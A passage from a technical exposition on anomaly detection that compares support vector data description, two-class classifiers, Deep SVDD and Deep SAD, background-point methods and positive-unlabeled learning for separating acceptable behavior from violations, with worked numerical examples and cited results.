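subject to ‖Φ(*x*<sub>i</sub>) − *c*‖² ≤ *R*² + ξ<sub>i</sub> and ‖Φ(*x*<sub>l</sub>) − *c*‖² ≥ *R*² − ξ<sub>l</sub>, with no negative slack. The constants *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> set the cost of each kind of error. The score now adds the weighted similarities to acceptable examples and subtracts those to known violations, and the first set of weights must exceed the second by exactly 1 in total.

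With a Gaussian kernel, the accepted set stays bounded unless the best ball's center *c* is exactly zero. A ball of radius 1 around the origin of the feature space satisfies every constraint without slack, so the best ball has *R*² ≤ 1. A behavior is inside the best ball when its score is at least (1 + ‖*c*‖² − *R*²)/2, which is at least ‖*c*‖²/2. If *c* is nonzero, this threshold is positive, and because the score still falls to zero far from the data, the ball excludes behaviors there.

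Known violations mostly affect the parts of the boundary near them. In the running example with σ = 1, a violation at (4, 0) has a similarity of 0.30 to the point (2.45, 0) on the right edge of the 95% disk, but only 0.00002 to (0, 2.45) at the top. The violation can push the right edge inward, but the acceptable examples and the kernel still almost entirely determine the rest of the boundary.

### The bias term of a two-class machine

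An operator who has both kinds of example might instead train an ordinary two-class support vector machine. With *y*<sub>i</sub> = 1 for acceptable examples and −1 for known violations, it accepts *x* when

Σ *y*<sub>i</sub>γ<sub>i</sub> *k*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *x*) + *b* > 0.

Training determines the bias *b*. *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) shows that the sign of *b* determines whether the accepted set is bounded. Far from all the examples, every Gaussian kernel value is close to zero, so the machine's output is close to *b*. The machine therefore rejects everything far away if *b* is negative and accepts everything far away if *b* is positive, in which case the rejected set is the bounded one. The same holds for any kernel that falls to zero with distance. Some software, including the widely used LibSVM library, subtracts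 the bias instead of adding it, which reverses the signs.

When the bias *b* is exactly zero, the accepted region can be bounded or unbounded. Suppose the only examples are an acceptable one at the origin and a violation at (4, 0). The two weights are then equal and *b* is zero, so the machine accepts every point nearer to the origin than to (4, 0). For any kernel width, this region is the unbounded half-plane where the first coordinate is less than 2.

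A simple case shows why few known violations are a risk. Suppose the kernel is so narrow that different examples have almost no similarity, and the machine can fit *p* acceptable examples and *m* known violations exactly. Each acceptable example then has weight 1 − *b* and each violation 1 + *b*. The optimization requires the two classes to have equal total weight, so *p*(1 − *b*) = *m*(1 + *b*), which gives

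*b* = (*p* − *m*)/(*p* + *m*).

With 350 acceptable examples and 50 known violations, *b* is 0.75. The machine accepts the entire plane except for a patch with a radius of about 1.3 widths around each known violation. If the numbers were reversed, *b* would be −0.75 and the accepted set would be bounded.

With wider kernels, the sign of the bias *b* depends on the arrangement of the examples as well as their number. Mendes Júnior and colleagues trained machines on an artificial data set in which a ring-shaped class surrounds two others. The bias was negative when the accepted class was one of the inner classes. When it was the ring, which nothing surrounded, the bias was positive and the accepted set was unbounded. On real data, most machines that separated one class from all the others had a negative bias, but only about half of those that separated one class from a single other class did.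 Symmetry would lead one to expect about half in the second case, since swapping the two labels reverses the sign of *b*.

Mendes Júnior and colleagues offer the informal explanation that violations from many classes tend to surround the accepted class. Known violations that lie in only a few directions do not surround it, and accepted examples usually outnumber them, so an operator has no reason to expect a negative bias.

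To make the bias *b* negative, they add a term λ*b* to the quantity that training minimizes. The total weight of the acceptable examples must then exceed that of the violations by λ. An ordinary machine requires the two totals to be equal, and data description requires a difference of 1. They prove that some λ makes *b* negative if the usual penalty constant for errors is at least 1. To find λ, they try a range of values and discard any that give a bias of zero or more. They tested the method on data ranging from images of letters to network intrusions, with some classes appearing only after training. It ranked first on most measures, and two methods based on extreme value statistics were close behind.

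A negative bias guarantees only that the accepted set is bounded. If the weights of the acceptable examples sum to *S*, the set can extend up to σ√(2 ln(*S*/|*b*|)) from the nearest acceptable example. For *S* = 100 and *b* = −0.01, that distance is 4.3 times the kernel width σ, which could be a sensible margin or an enormous one depending on σ.

### Contaminated data and high dimension

The ν-property is a problem when the training data contain violations. If 5% of the examples are violations and ν is 0.01, the learned set can exclude at most 1% of the examples, so it accepts at least four fifths of the violations. Raising ν to 0.05 allows the method to exclude them all, but it excludes the examples with the lowest scores, whether or not they are violations. Scattered violations score low because they have few neighbors, but violations in a tight cluster raise each other's scores, so the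 learned set may include them and exclude unusual acceptable examples.

Thomas and colleagues tested the effect of scattered stray points by spreading 5% of 1,000 points uniformly around two normal clusters. These points affected their calibrated method less than the standard one. This is the easier case because the stray points followed the same uniform distribution that the volume criterion assumes.

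The Gaussian kernel is less informative in high dimensions. Two points from a 100-dimensional standard normal distribution are typically about 14 units apart. With σ = 1, their similarity is about 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>, so every example is isolated. With σ = 10, it is about 0.37, but a violation from a distribution centered 4 units from the origin has a typical similarity of 0.34 to the acceptable examples. Similarity varies randomly between pairs by more than that difference. Averaging over many examples removes some of this noise, but even the exact ball containing 95% of the acceptable distribution excludes only 29% of such violations.

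### Deep versions

Complex data such as images and text usually need better features than a standard kernel provides. *Deep SVDD* learns the features and the ball together. A neural network φ with adjustable parameters maps each behavior to a point, and the most common version trains it to minimize

(1/*n*) Σ ‖φ(*x*<sub>i</sub>) − *c*‖²

plus a regularization term. The method then rejects behavior that the network maps too far from *c*.

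Without further restrictions, a network can reduce the average distance to zero by mapping every input to *c*, but it then accepts everything. Kernel methods avoid this because the user fixes Φ in advance. Ruff and colleagues list several remedies. A developer can restrict the network's architecture so that it can't represent a constant function, freeze features learned on another task, or penalize features that barely vary. The developer can also require the network to reconstruct its input from its output, which it could not do if every output were the same.

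Even without a full collapse, the ball bounds only the network's outputs. If those outputs do not depend on one measurement, the set of behaviors that the network maps into the ball extends without limit in that direction. Training favors this when acceptable examples differ in that measurement, because removing its effect brings their outputs closer together.

Known violations also discourage collapse, since the network must map them away from *c*, but they may prevent it only in their own direction. In the running example, let *c* be 0 and let the network output max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − 2), where *x*<sub>1</sub> is the first coordinate. The network maps about 98% of acceptable behavior exactly to *c* and the violation at (4, 0) to a distance of 2 from *c*. It also maps (0, 4), (0, −4) and (−4, 0) exactly to *c*, so it treats them as perfectly typical.

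## What unrepresentative violations do to a learned boundary

A two-class support vector machine may accept everything far from its examples, depending on the sign of its bias term. Other two-class classifiers can also accept behavior far from any example, because they estimate how much more common a behavior is among acceptable examples than among known violations. That ratio can be very large even where the behavior is extremely rare in both groups.

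### The ratio behind a classifier

Let *f* be the density of the acceptable examples, *g* the density of the known violations and *s* the acceptable share of the training data. With enough data and a flexible enough model, a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss approaches

P(acceptable | *x*) = *s f*(*x*) / (*s f*(*x*) + (1 − *s*) *g*(*x*)).

It accepts *x* when *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) exceeds (1 − *s*)/*s*. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) trains a classifier and uses the same identity in reverse to compute the density ratio from the classifier's odds.

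In one dimension, the running example has known violations centered at 4, with unit variance in both groups and equal weights. The ratio is exp(8 − 4*x*), the same as when the known violations served as the reference measure, so the classifier accepts everything below 2. At 0, the center of the acceptable examples, the odds in favor of "acceptable" are about 3,000 to 1. At −10 they are about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> to 1, although fewer than one acceptable behavior in 10<sup>23</sup> falls that far out.

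The classifier has estimated the ratio exactly. If every violation came from the known cluster, a behavior at −10 would almost certainly be acceptable. Its classification of that behavior is wrong only because other kinds of violation exist.

A finite sample does not even determine the ratio at −10. If the violations have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the accepted set is bounded and runs from −40.0 to 1.93. If the standard deviation is 0.9, the classifier accepts everything below 2.08 and also everything above 40.0, on the far side of the known violations. Fifty violations determine their standard deviation only to within about 0.1, which is too few to tell these cases apart. All three classifiers place a boundary near 2, where there are examples.

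*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) describes a similar case in the plane, with two normal distributions centered at (0, 0) and (3, 3). A classifier trained to separate them gave noticeably inaccurate estimates of the log ratio. Small samples make this worse. If a gap separates the two samples, logistic regression can always improve its fit by steepening its slope, so the estimate grows without limit. In the one-dimensional example, where the true slope is 4, ten examples of each class usually leave such a gap.

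*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes thin overlap, where the density ratio exists but has no upper limit, as with two normal distributions, from non-coverage, where the ratio does not exist because one distribution reaches places the other cannot. Known violations that come only from certain incidents are more likely to leave regions uncovered. In those regions, the data determine at most an upper and a lower bound, and the gap between them depends on added assumptions.

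### Adding a background

The level set methods described earlier avoid the problem by replacing the known violations with artificial points spread over the whole space. A learner can also combine the two. Suppose half the weight of the violation class stays on the known cluster and the other half goes to a uniform background on [−20, 20]. The background has density 1/40, so the classifier accepts *x* when

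*f*(*x*) > ½ *g*(*x*) + 1/80.

Far to the left, *g* is negligible but the constant is not, so the accepted set ends where *f* falls to 1/80. The set now runs from −2.63 to 2.09.

| | Known violations only | Half known, half background |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted set | everything below 2 | −2.63 to 2.09 |
| False rejection rate | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| False acceptance, violations around 4 | 2.3% | 2.8% |
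| False acceptance, violations around −4 | nearly 100% | 8.6% |

Adding the background has almost no downside here, and it lets the classifier catch more than 90% of a kind of violation that was absent from training. But the background ends at −20. Below that point the constant disappears, so the old ratio applies and the ideal classifier accepts everything again.

Widening the background moves that problem further out but lowers the background's density across the original range. On [−2,000, 2,000] the density is a hundred times lower, which moves the left edge of the accepted set to −4.02, so the classifier accepts about half of the violations around −4. The examples give no basis for choosing between the two ranges.

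### Two problems and a convergence theorem

Lau and colleagues propose this mixture of known and artificial violations as a general method, and name two problems with using known violations alone. They illustrate the first, which is worked out above, with a classifier trained on healthy patients and on sick patients with high blood pressure. A patient with dangerously low blood pressure is unlike both groups but closer to the healthy one, so the classifier labels that patient healthy.

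A second problem arises in learning when acceptable behavior and known violations occupy regions that touch but do not overlap. The ideal classifier's output then jumps from −1 to 1 at the border. Any continuous function must differ from it by at least 1 somewhere near the jump, so the usual proofs that neural networks converge do not apply. With a uniform background, the ideal output instead changes gradually, as the density of acceptable behavior falls to zero near the border and the background comes to outweigh it.

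The proof for this second remedy assumes that the density of acceptable behavior is continuous over the whole space. If acceptable behavior is uniform on a square, its density drops abruptly at the edges, and so does the ideal output, with or without a background.

The convergence theorem covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, *z*) for an input *z*. It assumes that the behavior space is the box [0, 1]<sup>*d*</sup>, that a noise condition like the one for level sets holds with exponent *q*, and that the ideal output has smoothness α. The network must also belong to a specified class and minimize a weighted hinge loss. With high probability, its excess risk is then at most of order

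((log *m*)<sup>4</sup> / *m*)<sup>α(*q* + 1)/(*d* + α(*q* + 2))</sup>,

where *m* is the smallest of three numbers: the acceptable examples, the known violations and the artificial points.

A developer can generate any number of artificial points, so *m* is usually the number of known violations, which are scarce. The quantity (log *m*)<sup>4</sup>/*m* exceeds 1 for every *m* from 5 to about 5,500, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee with fifty known violations. If α and *q* are both 1 and the logarithm is ignored, halving the bound takes about 6 times as much data in 2 dimensions, 91 times as much in 10 and 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> times as much in 100.

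Steinwart and colleagues warn that a low risk need not mean good detection. Their warning applies here too, because the theorem measures risk against the training mixture. Suppose acceptable behavior has half the total weight, and known violations and the background have a quarter each. If an unseen kind of violation occupies 1% of the box, accepting all of it raises the background's contribution to the risk by at most 0.25 percentage points.

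### What happened in the experiments

Lau and colleagues tested the method on network traffic, two sets of medical records, images of manufactured parts and harmful text. They trained on normal data and one kind of anomaly, then tested on the other kinds. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly the share of anomalies in the data for a random ranking.

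For network attacks, the known kind was privilege escalation. The columns show how many artificial points they added for each real training example:

| Attack | Random ranking | None | 1 per 1,000 | 1 per 1 | 20 per 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 0.431 | 0.345 | 0.744 | 0.793 | 0.763 |
| Probing | 0.197 | 0.180 | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.503 |
| Remote access | 0.218 | 0.543 | 0.598 | 0.609 | 0.553 |
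| Privilege escalation (known) | 0.007 | 0.609 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.298 |

Without artificial points, the classifier did worse than chance on two of the three unseen attacks. One would expect this if those attacks lie on the opposite side of normal traffic from the known attack, because the density ratio then ranks them as more acceptable than normal traffic. Adding one artificial point per thousand real examples removed most of the problem.

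The trade-off was weaker detection of the known attack, and the loss grew as the researchers added more points. They list privilege escalation among the kinds that improved, but its score fell from 0.609 to 0.486. Networks with eight or more layers scored exactly at the random baseline. The researchers attribute this to vanishing gradients, a training failure in which the error signal fades before it reaches the early layers.

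Across all five data sets, artificial points improved the plain classifier on 19 of 24 unseen kinds of anomaly, and two closely related classifiers on 16 and 19. A classifier built on an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) improved on 18, but 14 of those gains came from the images. Deep SAD, a method that starts from the one-class side, improved on only 9. With each of the last two methods, detection improved on only two of seven known kinds, and Lau and colleagues suggest that the artificial points diluted the information from the real anomalies.

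### When known violations do harm

A few years earlier, Ye and colleagues showed that training a one-class detector on known violations as well as normal data can make it worse. They compared detectors trained only on normal data with versions also trained on one kind of anomaly, and measured recall, the share of violations caught, under a cap on false rejections.

In data on cellular radio spectrum misuse, training on one kind of misuse that resembled normal use raised recall on that kind and a similar one from almost 0 to over 93%, but lowered recall on two dissimilar kinds by over 50%. The pattern was similar for images of clothing, with tops as the normal class and shirts as the known anomaly. Recall rose sharply for pullovers but stayed level or fell for some dissimilar items, such as boots.

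The harm largely disappeared when the known anomalies looked unlike the normal data. With sneakers as the known anomaly, recall on sneakers, sandals, boots and bags rose to 0.8 or more, and recall on the other classes stayed about the same. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to how much training has to change the detector's scores. Anomalies that resemble normal data require large changes, which affect other anomalies unevenly.

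The cap on false rejections makes this effect easy to reproduce in one dimension. Suppose the cap is 5% and the violation class is an equal mixture of the known cluster and a uniform background on [−20, 20].

- If the known violations are centered at 10, the accepted set runs from −1.96 to 1.96. The background alone would give the same set.
- If they are centered at 2, the accepted set runs from −2.89 to 1.66. Recall on the known kind rises from 52% to 63%, but recall on unseen violations around −3 falls from 85% to 55%.

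The learner can exclude more behavior near 2 only by rejecting more acceptable behavior on that side, and the cap then forces it to reject less of it on the other side. It can exclude violations at 10 without this trade-off because hardly any acceptable behavior lies near them.

Training on more varied known violations helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. When Ye and colleagues trained on shirts and sneakers together, most classes improved, but recall on trousers fell under all three weightings they tried.

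An operator could in principle measure the harm before deploying a detector. Ye and colleagues prove what size of validation sample guarantees an accurate estimate of the difference in recall between two detectors. Their bound requires more than 1.2 million labeled behaviors to guarantee an estimate within 10 percentage points with 95% probability when a tenth of the sample are violations. Those violations must also be representative, and an operator who had such a sample could train on it instead.

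### Starting from the one-class side

Görnitz and colleagues conclude that a detector should begin as a description of acceptable behavior and use known violations only to adjust it. Their method, SSAD, extends the version of support vector data description that uses known violations. It fits a ball mainly to unlabeled data, assumed to be mostly normal, and requires labeled normal and anomalous examples to lie on the correct side of the ball's boundary by a margin.

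In a test of SSAD with two anomaly clusters that appeared only after training, a supervised support vector machine and a semi-supervised method derived from classification scored below plain data description, which uses no labels. SSAD outperformed both methods and came close to its best score with labels for only about 15% of the data.

They also tested SSAD on web traffic, using 27 classes of real attack, none of which appeared in both the training and test data. Some attacks were disguised with ordinary web headers. Data description scored about 70% on these, on a measure that counts only very low false rejection rates. SSAD separated them almost perfectly once a randomly chosen 15% of the training data was labeled. It needed labels for only 3% when the method chose which examples a person should label, favoring those near the boundary and those in clusters with few labels. Labeling examples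 from those clusters makes the known violations more representative, provided that the unlabeled data contain other kinds of violation.

Deep SAD applies the same idea to neural networks. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, extend Deep SVDD, with its network φ and center *c*, to labeled data. For *n* unlabeled examples *x*<sub>i</sub> and *m* labeled ones *z*<sub>j</sub>, they minimize

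(1/(*n* + *m*)) [ Σ ‖φ(*x*<sub>i</sub>) − *c*‖² + η Σ (‖φ(*z*<sub>j</sub>) − *c*‖²)<sup>*y*<sub>j</sub></sup> ]

plus a regularization term, where *y*<sub>j</sub> is 1 for acceptable examples and −1 for known violations. The exponent −1 turns the squared distance into its inverse. A violation at squared distance 0.01 from the center therefore costs 100, while one at squared distance 10 costs 0.1. The network has a strong incentive to move violations away from *c* but little incentive to move them any particular distance, and nothing requires them to form a cluster. A simpler penalty, the negative squared distance, has no lower limit and made training diverge.

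Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SAD on three image datasets, treating one class as normal and taking labeled anomalies from only one of the other nine. When labels were few, Deep SAD detected anomalies from new classes better than a supervised classifier did, most clearly on CIFAR-10, the most complex dataset. Adding more kinds of labeled anomaly improved every method that used them, and the classifier eventually caught up on the two simpler datasets. Ruff and colleagues conclude that a developer with some labels should always use them as Deep SAD does.

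That advice seems to contradict Ye and colleagues, who found large losses with Deep SAD itself, but the two studies reported performance differently. Ruff and colleagues averaged it over all anomaly classes and over 90 combinations of normal and known class, and such an average can rise even when performance on one class falls sharply. Ye and colleagues reported each class separately, which is more useful to an operator worried about one particular unseen violation.

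Later comparisons are less favorable to specialized methods. *Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators* (2023) found that when the anomalies came from several classes, Deep SAD performed worse than Ruff and colleagues had reported. In *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026), Yao, Hou and colleagues ran over 700,000 experiments with 36 methods. On tabular data with 1% of anomalies labeled, the best specialized method, DevNet, had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.555. CatBoost, a general classifier built from decision trees, scored 0.521 and Deep SAD 0.379. With all anomalies labeled, CatBoost led with 0.883.

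Yao and colleagues also report that general classifiers, and networks pretrained on many tables, overtook the specialized methods when test data came from a different distribution. This suggests that classifiers don't always do worse on new kinds of violation. In many data sets, new anomalies may resemble the labeled ones closely enough for a classifier to catch them. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) is less favorable to classifiers trained on failure records, which overrepresent severe and easily identified failures. It recommends exploring combinations of a supervised model for familiar failures and an unsupervised detector for unprecedented ones.

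### Why neural networks stay confident far from the data

The one-dimensional classifier becomes more confident the further it gets from its data because its log odds, 8 − 4*x*, are linear. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that ReLU networks of any size share this behavior. The argument has three steps:

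1. A ReLU network divides the space into finitely many convex regions and computes a linear function plus a constant on each.
2. A ray from the origin cannot leave a convex region and later return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one for good.
3. In that last region, the difference between the outputs for two classes has the form *at* + *b*, where *t* is the distance along the ray. If *a* is not zero, the difference grows without limit, and the confidence in one class approaches 100%.

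The theorem holds for almost every direction if no region gives two classes the same linear part. Rescaling the network's confidence afterward does not help, because a quantity that grows without limit still does so when divided by a constant.

A network can also be highly confident that distant behaviors are unacceptable. For example, the function 3 − |*x*<sub>1</sub>| − |*x*<sub>2</sub>| is a small ReLU network that accepts only points in a bounded diamond and rejects distant points with increasing confidence. The sign of *a* in each direction determines whether the network accepts or rejects distant points there. Training on known violations from one side favors negative values of *a* on that side only.

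Deep SAD's score is a squared distance, so unlike a classifier's score, it cannot become steadily more favorable with distance. *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) uses the fact that this score is quadratic along any line within each region. On the last stretch of a ray, the score therefore either grows without limit, so that the detector rejects everything far enough out, or stays constant, as in the directions that a Deep SVDD network ignores.

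Hein and colleagues also prove that networks built from Gaussian bumps around the training examples approach equal confidence in every class far from the data. With two classes, that confidence is 50%, so an operator still has to decide to reject low-confidence inputs.

Their main theorem requires an unbounded space, and pixel values are bounded, but high confidence can also appear nearby. They multiplied the pixel values of random noise images by a growing factor until a normally trained network was 99.9% confident in some class. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the median factor was only 1.5. When they brought the scaled images back into the permitted pixel range, 98.7% of them still received more than 95% confidence.

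### Can background points fill a high-dimensional space?

Uniformly drawn background points cannot cover a space with hundreds of dimensions. Lau and colleagues represented each image by 1,024 numbers. Halving the range of each number divides that space into about 10<sup>308</sup> boxes, so any feasible number of background points leaves nearly all of them empty. In a unit cube with 1,024 dimensions, two random points are typically about 13.1 apart, and the nearest of 10,000 background points is still typically about 12.2 from a random point.

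Artificial points improved results most often on the images, which had the most dimensions and the fewest training examples. Lau and colleagues suggest that the known anomalies were sparsest there, so the added points strengthened a weak signal. The points evidently do not have to fill the space, since a network generalizes from a few of them. The useful question is how far toward the acceptable examples it generalizes.

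Uniform background points may constrain the learned boundary only loosely. In the earlier case of standard normal behavior in 100 dimensions with a uniform background on a cube of side 20, a thousand acceptable examples almost certainly all lie within 13 units of the origin, and a million background points almost certainly all lie more than 40 units away. A ball of radius 13 and a ball of radius 40 therefore fit the training data equally well, although the larger one has about 10<sup>49</sup> times the volume. Which one is learned depends on the training method's inductive bias. Both balls contain almost all of the violations centered 4 units from the origin.

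Hein and colleagues' experiments with images show the same limit. They trained networks to give equal confidence to all classes on noise, half of it uniform and half made by shuffling the pixels of training images, with both kinds then smoothed. For networks that sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 0.1. The average confidence on images outside the training data was:

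| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on worst cases near noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Worst cases near noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Training on noise eliminated the network's confidence on noise, but the network was still almost certain at some points close to the noise. Searching for those points during training largely removed them. Both methods also lowered confidence on images of house numbers, which neither had used in training. Neither method changed confidence on photographs of other objects, which were the unseen images most like the training data.

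A developer can instead learn a pattern that acceptable behavior satisfies and reject whatever breaks it. *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues that high dimensions affect such methods less than density estimates, because the underlying patterns usually do not become much more complex with more measurements. These methods need no background, but the developer has to assume that violations break the pattern.

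## Unlabeled behavior in place of missing violations

A log of ordinary use often contains unlabeled violations, including kinds missing from the known violations. *Positive-unlabeled learning*, or PU learning, compares such a log with the acceptable examples. If some behavior is more common in the log than the acceptable examples can account for, the excess must be violations, even if nobody can tell which entries they are. Unlike artificial background points, a log shows where violations occur.

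### Subtracting the acceptable share

Let π be the share of unlabeled behavior that is acceptable. For any region *G*, let P(*G*), V(*G*) and U(*G*) be the probabilities that an acceptable behavior, a violation and an unlabeled behavior fall in *G*. Unlabeled behavior is a mixture of the other two, so U(*G*) = πP(*G*) + (1 − π)V(*G*), and therefore

(1 − π)V(*G*) = U(*G*) − πP(*G*).

No term on the right-hand side requires labeled violations. If *G* is the learned set *Â*, then V(*Â*) is the false acceptance rate, so a learner that knows π can estimate this rate from acceptable examples and unlabeled behavior.

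Suppose that 80% of unlabeled behavior in the running example is acceptable, and that the violations are split equally among the four clusters. A learner whose known violations all come from the cluster around (4, 0) might accept the half-plane where the first coordinate is at most 2. This half-plane accepts 97.7% of acceptable behavior and 93.1% of unlabeled behavior. Together with the 80% share, these rates imply a false acceptance rate of about 74%. A test on the known violations alone would have estimated it at 2.3%.

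The estimate gets noisier as violations get rarer, because the last step divides by 1 − π. For the disk that holds 95% of acceptable behavior, 350 acceptable examples and 1,000 unlabeled behaviors give a standard error of about 8 percentage points. If violations made up only 1% of use, it would take about 100,000 of each to get a standard error of 10 points.

### Two estimators of the risk

The same subtraction lets a learner train a classifier. Let *L*<sup>+</sup>(*x*) be the classifier's loss on behavior *x* if *x* is acceptable, and *L*<sup>−</sup>(*x*) its loss if *x* is a violation. The risk is π times the average of *L*<sup>+</sup> over acceptable behavior, plus 1 − π times the average of *L*<sup>−</sup> over violations. Replacing the second part gives the *unbiased* estimator

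*R̂* = π mean<sub>P</sub>(*L*<sup>+</sup>) + [ mean<sub>U</sub>(*L*<sup>−</sup>) − π mean<sub>P</sub>(*L*<sup>−</sup>) ],

where mean<sub>P</sub> averages over the acceptable examples and mean<sub>U</sub> over the unlabeled ones. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses the same identity to steer diffusion models, a type of generative model.

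Suppose there are 100 acceptable examples and 100 unlabeled behaviors, π is 0.8, and each mistake counts as a loss of 1. If a rule rejects 5 of the acceptable examples and accepts 75 of the unlabeled behaviors, the first term is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and the bracket is 0.75 − 0.8 × 0.95 = −0.01, so *R̂* is 0.03. The bracket estimates the share of behavior in use that consists of violations the rule accepts. The true share cannot be negative, so the estimate is negative here only by chance.

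A flexible model can exploit this flaw. If a network memorizes the data, accepting every labeled example and rejecting every unlabeled one, *R̂* falls to −0.8. Minimizing the estimate therefore favors a useless classifier. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, replace the bracket with zero whenever it is negative:

*R̃* = π mean<sub>P</sub>(*L*<sup>+</sup>) + max{ 0, mean<sub>U</sub>(*L*<sup>−</sup>) − π mean<sub>P</sub>(*L*<sup>−</sup>) }.

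In the small example, *R̃* is 0.04. The floor alone would still give the memorizing network a perfect score of zero, so when the bracket falls too low on a batch, the training algorithm also takes a step that raises it. The new estimator is biased upward, but for any fixed classifier that accepts some violations, the bias shrinks exponentially as the sample sizes grow.

Kiryo and colleagues trained a small network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. With the unbiased estimator, the training risk fell below zero, and the network ended up worse on test data than one trained on 100 even and 50 odd labeled digits. The network trained with the non-negative estimator ended up better than both.

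Unlabeled behavior is not always a good substitute for representative violations. Kiryo and colleagues cite a proof that, for suitable losses and models, PU learning has a tighter error bound than ordinary classification when

π/√*n*<sub>P</sub> + 1/√*n*<sub>U</sub> < (1 − π)/√*n*<sub>V</sub>,

where the *n*s count acceptable examples, unlabeled behaviors and labeled violations. With 50 labeled violations and π = 0.8, this requires more than 800 acceptable examples, even with unlimited unlabeled behavior. With π = 0.99 it requires about 490,000. But the comparison assumes that the 50 violations are representative.

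### Testing acceptable against unlabeled behavior

A learner that caps the false rejection rate does not need to know π at all. Suppose acceptable behavior, violations and unlabeled behavior have densities *f*, *v* and *u*. Then

*u*(*x*)/*f*(*x*) = π + (1 − π) *v*(*x*)/*f*(*x*).

At a given false rejection rate, the best rule for separating acceptable behavior from violations rejects the points where *v*/*f* is highest. These are also the points where *u*/*f* is highest, as long as the unlabeled behavior contains some violations. Blanchard and colleagues therefore train a classifier to separate acceptable examples from unlabeled behavior, treating all the unlabeled behavior as violations. Among the rules that meet the cap on false rejections, they choose the one that accepts the least unlabeled behavior.

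With unlimited data from the running example and a cap of 5%, this gives roughly a square that extends 2.2 units from the origin in each axis direction. It catches about 96% of the violations, as the disk does, but the method has an advantage in higher dimensions. If the violations still lie along the first two axes in a 100-dimensional space, the best rule ignores the other 98 coordinates and still catches about 96%, while the ball catches 29%.

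The method can also find violations in the middle of acceptable behavior, which density level sets never do. Suppose 10% of unlabeled behavior is violations clustered around the origin with a standard deviation of 0.1. Rejecting a disk of radius 0.32 around the origin excludes 99% of these violations and 5% of acceptable behavior.

The guarantee is again weaker when violations are rare. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the excess false acceptance rate is at most 1/(1 − π) times the excess error on unlabeled behavior, where 1 − π is the share of violations in use. If the excess error is one percentage point, the excess false acceptance rate can be up to 5 points when violations make up 20% of use, and up to 100 points when they make up 1%.

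If the learner has a candidate class that contains *A*, a simpler rule works. It picks the candidate that contains all the acceptable examples and the fewest unlabeled ones. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) restates a theorem by Liu and colleagues from 2002 that this rule has error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the learner has

*k* ≥ *M* (*D* ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε

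examples of each kind, where *D* is the VC dimension and *M* is a constant. With enough acceptable examples, any candidate that contains them all misses little acceptable behavior. Since *A* is also such a candidate, the chosen one contains no more of the unlabeled examples than *A* does, which leaves little room for violations.

Half-planes therefore become learnable, although they are not learnable from acceptable examples alone. In the earlier case of 1,000 points on a circle, about half of an unlabeled sample falls on the single violation, so the violation is obvious.

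### When the acceptable share is identifiable

Estimating the false acceptance rate, unlike ranking behaviors, requires π, and the data alone do not determine π. Suppose 80% of the unlabeled behavior is acceptable. The data would look the same if only 50% were acceptable and 60% of the violations had the same distribution as acceptable behavior. Collecting more acceptable and unlabeled behavior would not distinguish the two cases.

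The usual remedy is to assume *irreducibility*, which means that the distribution of violations is not itself a mixture containing some portion of acceptable behavior. The share is then the largest one that fits the data. For every region *G*, U(*G*) is at least πP(*G*), so

π ≤ U(*G*)/P(*G*).

Under irreducibility, π equals the lowest value that this ratio approaches over all regions. In the running example, the disk of radius 1 around the origin holds 39.3% of acceptable behavior and 31.5% of unlabeled behavior, so π is at most about 80.0%. The example is not strictly irreducible, because the four clusters overlap slightly at the origin and their mixture contains 0.03% acceptable behavior. This shifts the estimate of π by less than 0.01 percentage points.

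Bekker and Davis list four assumptions that identify the share, from strongest to weakest. In terms of acceptable behavior and violations, they are:

1. The two classes do not overlap.
2. Some combination of values of the measurements occurs only in acceptable behavior.
3. Some region, of any shape, contains only acceptable behavior.
4. The violations are irreducible.

Irreducibility fails when some violations look exactly like acceptable behavior in the available measurements, as when a fraudulent payment has an ordinary amount, time and place. Suppose 30% of the violations in the running example are hidden in this way. The estimated acceptable share rises from 80% to 86%, because the learner counts the hidden violations as acceptable. For the 95% disk, the estimated false acceptance rate is still about 4%, but the true rate is about 32%.

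Blanchard and colleagues derive a lower confidence limit for the share of violations that holds for every distribution. If an operator chooses the 95% disk in advance and collects 10,000 acceptable and 10,000 unlabeled behaviors, the limit is typically about 16% when the true share is 20%. Blanchard and colleagues also prove that, even with irreducibility, no useful upper limit holds for every distribution unless the behavior space is finite. An operator may therefore be able to show that a log contains violations, but would need further assumptions to show that it contains none.

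### How the acceptable examples were chosen

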